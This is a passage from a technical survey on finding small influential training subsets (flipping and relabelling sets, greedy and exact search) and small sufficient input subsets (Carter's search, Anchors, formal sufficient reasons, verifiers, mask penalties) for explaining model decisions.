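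A large sample does not prevent this. Each observation's influence score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size, but one per cent of the data contains more observations as N grows, so their total influence approaches a constant. The standard error keeps shrinking, in proportion to 1/√N. Removing one per cent of a trial's participants could therefore reverse its conclusion even when the estimate is very precise. Broderick and colleagues show that robustness depends on the ratio Δ/σ, where Δ is the change needed to reverse the conclusion and σ measures the spread of the influence scores (the standard error is about σ/√N). If the ratio is larger than √(α(1 − α)), the method cannot predict a reversal from removing a share α. For one per cent, this limit is about 0.1. With 10,000 observations, an effect five standard errors from zero has a ratio of 0.05, which is below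 the limit.

They advise readers to be more cautious about applying such results to populations that differ somewhat from the one studied, but they do not recommend discarding the results.

### Adaptive selection with refitting

One-pass selection never looks at the data again after the first fit. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that influential observations can obscure one another, which statisticians call *masking*. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives a simple example. Suppose we want to lower the mean, so that a positive score means that removing the number should make the mean fall:

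| Number | Score with all four present | Score once 10 is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | – |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.33 |

The 10 masks the fact that removing the 3 can lower the mean. While the 10 is present, the mean is 4, so removing the 3 would raise it. Once the 10 is gone, the mean is 2, and removing the 3 lowers it to 1.5.

Adaptive greedy selection deals with this by updating the scores:

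1. Score every observation that remains, using the current fit.
2. Remove the one with the largest score.
3. Refit the model to the rest.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the conclusion changes.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) credits a similar stepwise procedure to Belsley and colleagues (1980), who used it to find groups of outliers. Kuschnig and colleagues presented two adaptive algorithms for linear regression. A 2022 version of their paper explores three and applies them to earlier studies in development economics. Removing k observations takes up to k refits, which requires little computation for a regression but a great deal for a large neural network.

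The procedure never puts an observation back, so it can still miss the best subset when, for example, the best set of three doesn't contain the best set of two. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which one point has the largest effect by itself, but the best set of three doesn't include it. Hu and colleagues prove that one-pass selection can fail even in linear regression, and find that the adaptive version partly corrects this failure.

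### An exact search for one regression coefficient

For a single coefficient in a linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to solve the problem exactly. First remove from the variable of interest and from the outcome whatever the other variables explain. Write xᵢ for what is left of the variable, and rᵢ for the residual, the gap between the outcome and the fitted line. The coefficient β̂ then falls, when the set S is removed, by exactly

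W(S)/G(S) = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the observations that remain).

The ratio is not additive, even though its numerator and denominator are. A set can be influential because its members pull strongly on the line or because the data that remain without it no longer constrain the line well.

The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible ratio, such as zero. A set's ratio exceeds η exactly when W(S) − ηG(S) is positive. For a fixed η, this difference is a constant plus the sum of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ² over the observations in the set, so the k observations with the largest values of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ² form the best set for that guess. That set's ratio becomes the next guess, and the algorithm stops when the set no longer changes. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final set has the largest possible ratio of any set of size k. In their speed tests, the algorithm took at most six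 rounds, and it chose 100,000 observations out of a million in under a fifth of a second.

We can use exact search to check the earlier results. With one-pass selection, Broderick and colleagues had to remove between 1 and 16 households to reverse the sign in each of seven microcredit trials, including the one in Mexico. Exact search shows that removing at most 15 is enough, so one-pass selection came close on these simple regressions. Adaptive selection also usually came close to the largest possible effect, although it often chose different households. But in the Mongolian trial, one early choice prevented it from finding the best sets for the rest of the search, and its effect fell further below the largest possible one.

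The method requires a target with this ratio form. Konrad and Kuschnig expect that classifiers and neural networks would need an approximation or a different search.

### The smallest flipping set

The methods described so far fix the number of training examples to remove, then find the effect of removing them. Yang and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip one prediction, and offer two algorithms for doing this with binary classifiers.

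Algorithm 1 estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability. It sorts the examples by how far their removal would move the prediction towards the other class, then adds the estimated changes to the original probability one by one until the result crosses the decision threshold, usually 0.5. If it never crosses the threshold, the algorithm reports failure. The algorithm is close to a procedure by Broderick and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues learned of only during peer review.

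Algorithm 2 tries to shrink the result:

1. Run Algorithm 1 to get a candidate set.
2. Update the parameters approximately, as if the candidate set had been removed.
3. Recompute the Hessian on the remaining examples and rescore the members of the candidate set.
4. Look for a smaller group within the candidate set that should flip the prediction by itself.
5. Repeat until the set stops shrinking.

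The procedure took 2.3 passes on average. Unlike adaptive greedy selection, it cannot add an example that Algorithm 1 missed, because it only discards members of the first candidate set.

Yang and colleagues tested both on five collections of text: film reviews, student essays (top grade or not), short texts expressing joy or sadness, hate speech, and tweets. The training sets ranged from 6,920 to 18,000 examples. The models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, and their inputs were either word counts or numerical summaries of the text from BERT, a language model from 2018. For every set found, the researchers retrained the model without it to see whether the prediction flipped.

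| Data and input | Set found | Flip confirmed, Algorithm 1 | Flip confirmed, Algorithm 2 | Average size, Algorithm 1 | Average size, Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, word counts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Reviews, BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essays, word counts | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Essays, BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotion, word counts | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
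| Emotion, BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

The percentages in the table are shares of the test examples. The sets from Algorithm 2 average between 1 and 4.4 per cent of the training data, and many contain only tens of examples. Yang and colleagues' statement that removing a set almost always flips the prediction fits the film reviews with word counts, but not the tweets with BERT, where about a quarter of the sets from Algorithm 2 failed to flip it. Algorithm 2, which they describe as the better method, finds smaller sets but has fewer confirmed flips in eight of the ten rows.

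A likely reason is that Algorithm 1 tends to take more examples than it needs. In a logistic regression, the probability changes quickly around 0.5 and slowly near 0 and 1. If the slope at a prediction of 0.9 stayed constant, the raw score would have to shift by about 4.4 to bring the probability to 0.5, but a shift of 2.2 is enough. The extra examples give the larger sets a safety margin, and Algorithm 2 removes some of them.

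The same distortion may also explain the low rate on essays. For a prediction of 0.01, the straight-line approximation requires a shift of about 50 when 4.6 would be enough, so the summed scores may never reach it. The classifier probably made many very confident predictions, because only a tenth of the training essays had the top grade and it was right 97 per cent of the time. A search can therefore fail even when removing some set of examples would flip the prediction. For example, removing every training essay without a top grade would almost certainly flip a "no", but the summed scores do not show this.

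Yang and colleagues plotted the size of the set against the predicted probability, which the model already outputs, to see whether size adds any information. As expected, predictions further from 0.5 tended to need larger sets, but removing a small set would also flip many predictions the model was confident about. They suggest that size could serve as a further measure of uncertainty, though they did not test whether predictions with small flipping sets are less reliable.

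### Relabelling instead of removing

People are more likely to object to an example's label than to its presence in the data, and correcting the label keeps the example. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose labels would have to change to flip a prediction. Relabelling replaces an example with an altered copy, so its estimated effect is again the difference between two influence scores. The rest of the search works like Algorithm 1. The method is limited to two classes and a convex loss.

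Relabelling can change a prediction with far fewer examples than removal. Averaged over a sample of test points, the relabelling sets contained 67 examples for loan applications, 139 for film reviews and 49 for hate speech, compared with 440, 637 and 412 in the removal sets from Algorithm 2. The relabelling sets made up 0.3 to 2 per cent of the training data.

The search found a set of training points to relabel for between 61 and 100 per cent of test points, depending on the data, and retraining confirmed a flipped prediction for between 39 and 87 per cent. On essays, only about half of the sets it found flipped the prediction when the model was retrained. These results fall short of the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than two per cent of the training points can "always" flip a prediction.

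Yang, Xu and Yu also tested whether the sets could help find wrong labels. They switched 30 per cent of the training labels, then searched for sets of examples whose relabelling or removal would correct the resulting mistakes. On hate speech, 87 per cent of the examples in the relabelling sets had switched labels. On the loan data, only 34 per cent did, close to the 30 per cent in the training data as a whole, compared with 63 per cent in the larger removal sets. A smaller set gives a reviewer fewer examples to check, but doesn't always contain a higher share of errors.

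### When to stop

These methods differ in what ends the search. To compare the rules, suppose a decision changes when the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 falls below 1.75:

| Stopping rule | Numbers removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of exactly two | 10 and 3 | The mean falls to 1.5, and the decision flips |
| No positive score left | 10 | The mean falls to 2, and the decision stands |
| Predicted flip | None | The search fails, because the predicted mean never falls below 2.5 |
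| Flip confirmed by refitting | 10 and 3 | The mean falls to 1.5, and the decision flips |

A fixed budget makes different predictions comparable because the same number of examples is removed for each. But the user has to choose the budget, and two was the right number here only by luck. Stopping when no positive score is left only prevents the search from selecting examples that seem to work against the goal. In a large data set about half the scores may be positive, so in practice people use this rule together with a budget.

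Stopping at the predicted flip determines the subset's size without retraining. The two flipping-set papers use this rule, and *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies it to genetics to find how few cells would have to be dropped to reverse a conclusion about a gene. Its weakness is that it keeps adding scores until the prediction flips, even if the total change is too large for first-order estimates to be accurate. Broderick and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error shrinks faster than the bound on the effect as the removed share of the data gets smaller. They add that the constants in their proof are too loose to determine how small that share must be for a given data set.

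The approximation can miss a possible flip, as in the example, or predict a change that does not happen. In the cash-transfer study, it predicted that removing 53 observations would make the effect on better-off households in one period significantly negative, but the refitted estimate was −11.7 with a standard error of 7.1, which is not significant. It did worse in a more elaborate model of the microcredit trials when the target was a variance close to zero, where a straight-line prediction can be negative even though a variance cannot.

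Retraining without the chosen examples shows whether removing them flips the prediction. If it does, the smallest set that flips it is no larger than this one. If it doesn't, removing a few more examples may be enough, as Broderick and colleagues thought likely in the cash-transfer case. When training involves randomness, retraining once may not be conclusive.

### Contesting a decision

One essay that Yang and colleagues examined shows how a student might contest a grade. The essay, about a brave cyclist, deserved the top grade, but the classifier gave it a lower one. According to Algorithm 2, removing a single training essay would have reversed the decision. That training essay discusses the mood of a memoir and had received a lower grade, though Yang and colleagues don't say whether that grade was correct. They suggest that the student could call the training essay irrelevant to an essay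 about a cyclist.

This seems a weak argument unless the label is wrong. A classifier learns from thousands of essays on other subjects, and a prediction near the threshold will often depend on some of them. An example can decide a prediction and still belong in the training set. Yang and colleagues say that the examples they find may be sound and that a person has to judge them.

The case is stronger when the set exposes a pattern of bad labels. Yang, Xu and Yu gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and marked 90 per cent of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. For test applicants with tag X whom the model misclassified, 60 per cent of the examples in the relabelling sets came from the falsified records, compared with 23 per cent for those with tag Y. An applicant who could show this would have evidence that the data were faulty, not just that the decision was close.

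Several sets of training examples may flip the same prediction, so the person contesting a decision and the organisation defending it could each point to a different set. If training is random, the set may also change with the random seed. The same search would also help someone corrupt a fair decision, by showing them which labels to falsify.

Small influential sets can also arise by chance, even in sound data. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, work out how large the greatest influence should be under ordinary sampling variation, to test whether an observed set's influence is excessive. Their motivating example is the finding that rugged terrain hinders economic development, but not in Africa, and they ask what to conclude if two small island nations account for the exception. Their test applies to linear least-squares regression, and they give no equivalent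 for classifiers, such as those used to assess students or loan applicants.

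## Finding the smallest part of the input that suffices

A student contesting a grade can also ask what in the essay itself led to it. One possible answer is the smallest part of the input that would still lead the model to the same decision, such as a few phrases that get the same grade when the rest of the essay is masked. Carter and colleagues call this a *sufficient input subset*. A user can find one just by running the model, without gradients or a second network trained to produce explanations.

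Carter and colleagues prefer sufficient subsets, which support the decision by themselves, to flipping sets, whose removal changes the decision. A search for flipping sets can pick up adversarial artefacts, which change the model's output but mean little to a person. The parts it finds may also matter only in combination with the rest of the input.

### Masking everything, then rebuilding

Let f(x_S) be the model's output when the parts in S keep their values and every other part has its mask value, which for Carter and colleagues is usually the feature's average. For an input whose output reaches the threshold τ, they look for a collection of subsets that do not overlap and that meet three criteria:

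1. Each subset is sufficient, so f(x_S) ≥ τ.
2. No smaller subset inside it is also sufficient.
3. Once the whole collection is masked, the output falls below τ.

Checking every subset would take too long, so they use a greedy search:

1. Start with the full input. Try masking each remaining part, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until no part remains, and record the order.
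2. Start again from the fully masked input and restore the parts in reverse order, beginning with the one that lasted longest, until f(x_S) ≥ τ. The restored parts form a sufficient subset.
3. Take this subset out of the input. If the remainder still reaches τ, repeat steps 1 and 2 on it. Otherwise stop.

In the earlier example with three elements, the value is 0.9 whenever c remains, 0.8 when only a and b remain, and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.7. The first round of masking goes like this:

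| Elements left | Value after masking each one | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a: 0.9, b: 0.9, c: 0.8 | Mask a (tied with b) |
| b, c | b: 0.9, c: 0 | Mask b |
| c | c: 0 | Mask c |

Element c lasted longest, so the rebuilding starts with it. Restoring c alone gives a value of 0.9, so the first subset is {c}. The remaining elements, a and b, still give a value of 0.8 together, so the search runs again on them. Masking either one now lowers the value to 0. In the rebuilding, restoring one leaves the value at 0, and restoring the other as well raises it to 0.8, so the second subset is {a, b}. No elements remain, so the search stops.

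The backward search tests each element together with all the others that remain, so it finds the pair a and b, which a search that builds upwards can miss. Carter and colleagues prove that their search meets all three criteria when the output is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features. The search also finds the right subsets when the model accepts any one of several separate patterns, as in this example, or requires all of them at once.

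Keeping the subsets separate makes the search manageable and the list short, but it can hide alternatives. In the review where either "tastes" and "good" or "tastes" and "refreshing" were enough, the search could report only one pair, because both contain "tastes". Masking the whole collection changes the decision, but the collection need not be a smallest flipping set. In the example it contains all three elements, although removing a and c would be enough. If the fully masked input already reaches τ, the search returns nothing, since no particular part of the input is needed for the decision.

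### Why the search goes past the threshold

Stopping the masking as soon as the output would fall below τ may be quicker, but it can leave a larger subset than necessary. Carter and colleagues give the example of an image of a handwritten 9, with τ set to 0.7. As they masked pixels, the output dropped below 0.7 and later rose above it again. Stopping at the first drop would have given a much larger subset, with an output of 0.700, than the full search did. The full search's subset had an output of 0.704, and the pattern in it was easier to see.

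The output can recover because some parts count against the decision. Suppose a film review consists of the words "great", "not" and "boring", and a classifier calls it positive if the output reaches 0.7:

| Words that remain | Output |
|---|---|
| great, not, boring | 0.9 |
| great, boring | 0.6 |
| not, boring | 0.5 |
| great, not | 0.3 |
| great | 0.9 |
| not, or boring | 0.1 |

Masking any one word takes the output below 0.7, so a search that stopped after trying single words would return the whole review. The full search masks "not" first, then "boring", and finds that "great" alone is enough to keep the output at 0.7 or above.

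The search can miss the smallest sufficient subset. If "not boring" had an output of 0.65 instead of 0.5, the search would mask "great" first and return all three words, even though "great" alone is still enough. Carter and colleagues prove only that removing any single part from the subset would lose the decision, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one among those the search passed through. Removing two parts together might still preserve the decision, so the search satisfies the second criterion only approximately.

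Masking p parts this way takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model. In the three-element example, the two rounds take nine runs, one more than testing all eight subsets would. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the first round takes 307,720 runs, which is feasible for a small network, while the number of subsets has 237 digits. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of parts and in proportion to the number of subsets found. The runs within each step don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

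The threshold τ determines how large the subsets are and how many there are. If τ were 0.85 in the three-element example, {c} would still be sufficient but {a, b} would not. Carter and colleagues set τ differently for each task. Because the rebuilding stops as soon as the output reaches τ, a subset preserves the decision but often not the model's original confidence.

### Beer, DNA and digits

Carter and colleagues first applied the method to beer reviews. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted predictions of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and at most 0.45 as strongly negative. The median sufficient subset contained 3.9 per cent of the text and the longest 17.3 per cent. Most reviews had only one or two sufficient subsets.

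For some reviews, people had marked the sentences about aroma. When Carter and colleagues masked everything else, the prediction often fell substantially, in one case from 0.93 to 0.62. They conclude that the network based many decisions on words that a person would not consider relevant. When the marked sentences were enough to preserve the prediction, the sufficient subsets tended to lie within them.

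The DNA experiment had a better standard of comparison than a person's idea of the relevant words, which may not be the words the model used. Biologists already know the short DNA patterns, called motifs, that many transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) recognize. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each recording which DNA sequences a particular transcription factor binds to. They trained a convolutional network on each and explained the top tenth of its predictions. The sufficient subsets matched the known motifs more closely than subsets built from attribution scores did. The search does not favour neighbouring positions, but for one protein that they examined in detail, the subsets were short sequences that corresponded to different aspects of its motif. A close match suggests both that the network learned the motif and that the search found it, although a poor match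 would not have shown which of the two had failed.

Sufficient subsets also helped explain errors on handwritten digits. Carter and colleagues altered an image of a 9 so that a convolutional network classified it as a 4 with high confidence. The change was hard to see, but the altered image's sufficient subsets contained patterns typical of a 4.

Carter and colleagues then grouped the subsets from many inputs by similarity, to see what a model relies on in general. One cluster for the digit 4 consisted of parallel slanted lines, which do not occur in other digits. Clustering also revealed differences between two models with similar accuracy: a convolutional network that classified 99.1 per cent of the test digits correctly, and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without convolutions, that classified 98.3 per cent correctly. When they pooled the two models' subsets for the digit 4,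 most clusters contained subsets from only one model. The convolutional network relied mostly on connected strokes in a small part of the image, and the perceptron on pixels spread across the whole digit. A subset that was sufficient for one model was usually not sufficient for the other. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network would be more likely than the perceptron to mistake another handwritten character for a 4 if it shared some of the strokes of a 4.

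They found a similar contrast on beer reviews. Some clusters, such as "delicious" and "very nice", came only from a convolutional network, while the LSTM supplied 70 per cent of a cluster of combinations such as "complex aroma". General praise was enough for the convolutional network to make its prediction, which suggests it was worse than the LSTM at separating a beer's aroma from its taste or look.

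### What it means to suffice

All these results depend on one mask value per feature. Researchers have also used two stricter conditions, in which the decision must hold for most of the values that the other features could take, or for all of them. The three can disagree. Suppose a model approves any loan applicant with a high income unless the number in its bankruptcy field is above 0.5. The field contains 1 for applicants with a past bankruptcy and 0 for everyone else. Whether a high income suffices for approval depends on the condition and on how common bankruptcies are:

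| Condition on the decision | 30% have a past bankruptcy | 2% have a past bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds when the field contains the average | Yes (0.3 is below 0.5) | Yes (0.02 is below 0.5) |
| Holds for at least 95% of sampled applicants | No (70%) | Yes (98%) |
| Holds for every possible applicant | No | No |

#### Most sampled inputs

The best-known method that uses sampling is *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018). An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "the review contains 'great'" or "education is at most high school". Its *precision* is the probability that the model makes the same decision on a random variation of the input that still satisfies the rule. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. Among the rules whose precision reaches a threshold, the method looks for the one with the greatest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) describes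 the basic search:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend it with each available condition in turn, which gives a set of candidate rules.
3. Sample variations of the input and estimate each candidate's precision.
4. If any candidates reach the threshold, return the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise, keep the most precise one and go back to step 2.

The method builds the rule up from an empty one, so it can fail when features matter only in combination. Sampling makes this failure less likely. Suppose c is absent in the three-element example, and each sample includes a and b with probability one half unless the rule fixes them. The decision is then "yes" in a quarter of the samples under the empty rule, in half when the rule fixes a, and in all when it fixes both. Fixing a alone now helps because b is sometimes present. The full method also keeps several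 of the best candidates at each step to reduce the risk of a bad early choice (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

Precision is estimated from samples, so the stopping rule is a statistical test. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that the default implementation for text requires a precision of 0.95. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, 738 samples are enough to estimate one rule's precision to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced an early version of anchors and used bounds of this kind to decide when one condition was better than the others. The later version uses the KL-LUCB algorithm, which uses more of the samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Even a rule that passes the test may give the wrong decision for one sample in twenty, and its true precision has a small chance of being below the threshold.

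The text implementation looks for the shortest anchor, because shorter anchors tend to apply to more texts. It doesn't calculate coverage, which would require a collection of other texts. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. Stating an explanation as a rule is useful in practice because the reader can tell when it applies.

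The precision of an anchor depends on how one samples the variations, which may be inputs that hardly ever occur. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, therefore fit a model of the data and use it to estimate the likely values of the missing features, given those in the explanation. They then use the classifier's average output, because calculating the probability that the decision stays the same is NP-hard even for very simple models. The average can be computed efficiently for several kinds of model and also distinguishes a confident decision from a borderline one.

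The average output also gives a lower bound on the probability of the same decision. If T is the decision threshold, E the average output and U the highest output possible with the chosen features fixed, the probability is greater than

(E − T)/(U − T).

For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a maximum of 1 and an average of 0.9, the decision stays the same with probability above 0.8. If it changed at least 20% of the time, the average would be below 0.9, because each changed decision contributes less than 0.5 and each unchanged one at most 1.

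Carter and colleagues take the usual approach of fixing the level of sufficiency and looking for a small subset. Wang and colleagues instead allow at most k features and look for the subset with the highest average output. If several subsets do equally well, they choose the one whose values are most common in the data. Limiting the size keeps explanations short, but the best subset within the limit may still give only a weak guarantee.

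#### Every possible input

A *formal sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. It is the strictest of the three conditions, and a reader can rely on it without knowing about mask values or sampling. But a set fails the condition if even one rare combination of the other values changes the decision. In the loan example, the explanation would have to add "no bankruptcy" even if only one applicant in a million had gone bankrupt. Wang and colleagues object that such explanations often need many features, which makes them harder to understand.

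For inputs with a fixed number of features, a sufficient reason always exists, because the whole input is one. A text or graph may have none, because it can be part of a larger one with a different label. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative. If an explanation must guarantee the decision for every text that contains it, even the whole of the shorter review is not sufficient. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves that sufficient explanations exist for every input in a task exactly when no input is contained in another with a different label.

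They found such pairs in nine of ten datasets, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and the sentiment of texts. In MUTAG, which labels molecules by whether they cause mutations, 14 per cent of the molecules are contained in a molecule with the opposite label. No classifier that reproduces the labels in these nine datasets can have a sufficient explanation for every input. Requiring only a high probability does not always help, because for some inputs that probability has a limit below 1, whatever the explanation. Masking avoids the problem because it only removes parts, and the whole input always passes. But Weinbauer and colleagues also identify tasks in which explanations that pass this weaker test provide no information about the classifier.

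### Minimal is easier than smallest

For formal sufficient reasons, a single pass through the features finds a minimal subset, meaning one that contains no smaller sufficient subset. The search considers the features in any order and drops each one if those that remain are still sufficient. A feature that had to stay doesn't need to be checked again, because removing others can only make it more necessary. This takes one check per feature, whereas the number of runs in Carter and colleagues' search grows with the square of the number of features.

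The order determines which subset remains. In the three-element example, going through a, b and c in that order leaves {c}, the smallest. Starting with c instead leaves {a, b}, which is minimal but twice as large. Finding the smallest subset may therefore require trying a huge number of orders.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects proven results on how hard these problems are. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Finding the smallest one is harder for neural networks. Under standard assumptions, even a program that could solve NP-complete problems instantly would need more than polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of features that could change the decision is easier. It takes polynomial time for decision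 trees and is NP-hard for neural networks.

Requiring only a high probability makes the search harder. Finding even a minimal subset is then NP-hard for decision trees, because adding a feature can lower the probability. Suppose the loan model also approves applicants with a past bankruptcy if they have large savings, and one such applicant has a high income. Income alone might make approval 98 per cent likely. Adding the bankruptcy to the explanation lowers this, and then adding the savings raises it to 100 per cent. A search that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, as it did with "great", "not" and "boring".

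Bassan, Huang and Katz also prove that for neural networks and large collections of decision trees, no efficient method can guarantee a subset within any bounded factor of the smallest size, unless P = NP. This holds even if the missing values can come from only one data point, which is close to using a single mask value. Carter and colleagues' search therefore lacks a guarantee because the problem is hard, but the result concerns the worst case, and the search may do well on typical inputs.

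It is easier to find which features a model needs on average over all inputs than which it needs for a single prediction. Adding a feature to a subset never makes it less sufficient on average, so removing features one at a time does lead to a minimal subset. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. However, the result describes the model's general behaviour and cannot explain a particular decision.

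### Proving that a subset suffices

For a neural network, even checking that a subset guarantees the decision is difficult, because the other features have too many possible values to try. Programs called neural-network verifiers can prove that no input in a given region changes the decision. Each check is NP-hard, and researchers usually make it more manageable by letting the other features vary only within a small distance of their actual values. The proof then covers only inputs within that distance.

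Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a simpler kind of network. A *neural additive model* passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the outputs. One can therefore calculate how far each feature could lower the total separately from the others, then keep the features that could lower it most.

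Suppose the total is 2, the model predicts "yes" when the total is at least 0, and four features could lower the total by 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.3. If we keep the first feature fixed, the others can lower the total by at most 1.9, so the first feature alone is a sufficient explanation. A single pass that starts by dropping the first feature would have to keep the second and third, which form a minimal explanation but not the smallest one.

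Once the verifier has ranked the features, it can find the smallest explanation by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, so the number of checks on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues compared this with the usual single pass, using either the order in which the features were listed or an order based on the model's sensitivity to them:

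| Dataset | Average size and time, additive method | Single pass, listed order | Single pass, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The explanations were often much smaller, but on the credit data the sensitivity order did almost as well. The new method was substantially faster on the first two datasets, as the paper claims, but on home-equity loans it was the slowest of the three methods.

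They also tested replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds on the two loan datasets and gave smaller explanations, averaging about three features. But the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of these explanations on credit and 25 per cent on home-equity loans, because the samples had skipped values at which the decision could change. Anchors tolerates a few such values by design, so this does not directly test its guarantee, but it shows how easily an explanation based on sampling can look sufficient for every input when it is not. Verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so users of those models still have to rely on masking or sampling.

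## Penalties, budgets and stopping rules for masks and image regions

Carter and colleagues' search would need about 1.26 billion runs of the model to find one sufficient subset of pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. Researchers who explain image models therefore often choose the subset by optimization. They define an objective that combines a mask's effect on the prediction with limits on the mask's size and shape, then adjust the whole mask at once to improve the objective.

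### What the penalties do

A mask m gives each element a number between 0 and 1. A 1 keeps the element, a 0 replaces it with its mask value, and anything in between blends the two. A half-kept pixel doesn't belong to any subset, but intermediate values let a computer follow the gradient of the model's output instead of testing elements one by one. Write f(m) for the target function on the masked input. To find a part that preserves the prediction, minimize

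−f(m) + λ × size(m) + μ × roughness(m).

To find a part whose removal destroys the prediction, minimize

f(m) + λ × size(1 − m) + μ × roughness(m),

where 1 − m marks what the mask takes away. The user sets the positive weights λ and μ. The two versions correspond to the searches for small sufficient subsets and small flipping sets, except that they trade the output against size and do not require it to cross a threshold.

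The usual measure of size is the L1 norm, which adds up the mask's values. Covert and colleagues describe it as a continuous stand-in for the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries. If f were additive, the best mask would keep exactly those elements that add more to the output than the penalty's weight, λ. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the L1 term produces masks that are zero at many pixels and large only at the most important ones.

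Roughness is usually measured by *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. For four pixels in a row, the masks 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 both have an L1 size of 2, but the first has a total variation of 1 and the second has 3. Penalizing total variation favours connected patches over scattered specks, which may be adversarial artefacts.

In text, a contiguity penalty serves the same purpose by penalizing each switch between selected and unselected words. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes the combination of sparsity and contiguity penalties as common to models that select words, whatever their training method. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) gives a size penalty that pulls the selected share of the text towards a preset level, so it also penalizes selecting too few words.

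An information limit measures content instead of area. It adds noise to the input and penalizes the amount of information about the original that remains. Keeping a large patch of plain sky therefore adds less to the penalty than keeping a small patch of dense detail.

### From learned rationales to fixed areas

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei and colleagues (2016) built the selection into the model. One network, the generator, selects a few words, called a *rationale*, and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. The researchers trained both networks together, without examples of good rationales. Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so they sampled rationales and used the resulting losses to estimate how to change the generator.

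A rationale of this kind shows what the predictor received, but it doesn't explain a model already trained on whole texts. To explain such a model, one can keep it fixed and train only the generator. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) uses this variant as a baseline, with one generator selecting words for the positive class and another for the negative. Another weakness of joint training is that the generator and predictor could develop a private code. If the generator selected "the" in every favourable review and "a" in every hostile one, the predictor could classify every review correctly from words that explain nothing.

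In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) optimized a separate mask for each image against a fixed classifier, without using a generator. In their "deletion game", the mask removes the smallest region that makes the class score drop sharply, and in their "preservation game" it keeps the smallest region that maintains the score. They replaced the removed region with a constant colour, noise or a blur. To avoid adversarial solutions, they added a total-variation penalty, optimized a coarse mask and then enlarged it, and shifted the image slightly at random during the search. Covert and colleagues consider these tricks key to the method's visually convincing results.

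The price λ causes a difficulty, because the same price can buy very different amounts on different inputs. Suppose the table gives the highest output that any one, two or three regions of a photograph can produce, before and after subtracting λ for each region:

| Regions kept | Photo 1: output | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | Photo 2: output | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
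| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.90 | **0.70** | **0.40** | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.30** | −0.15 |

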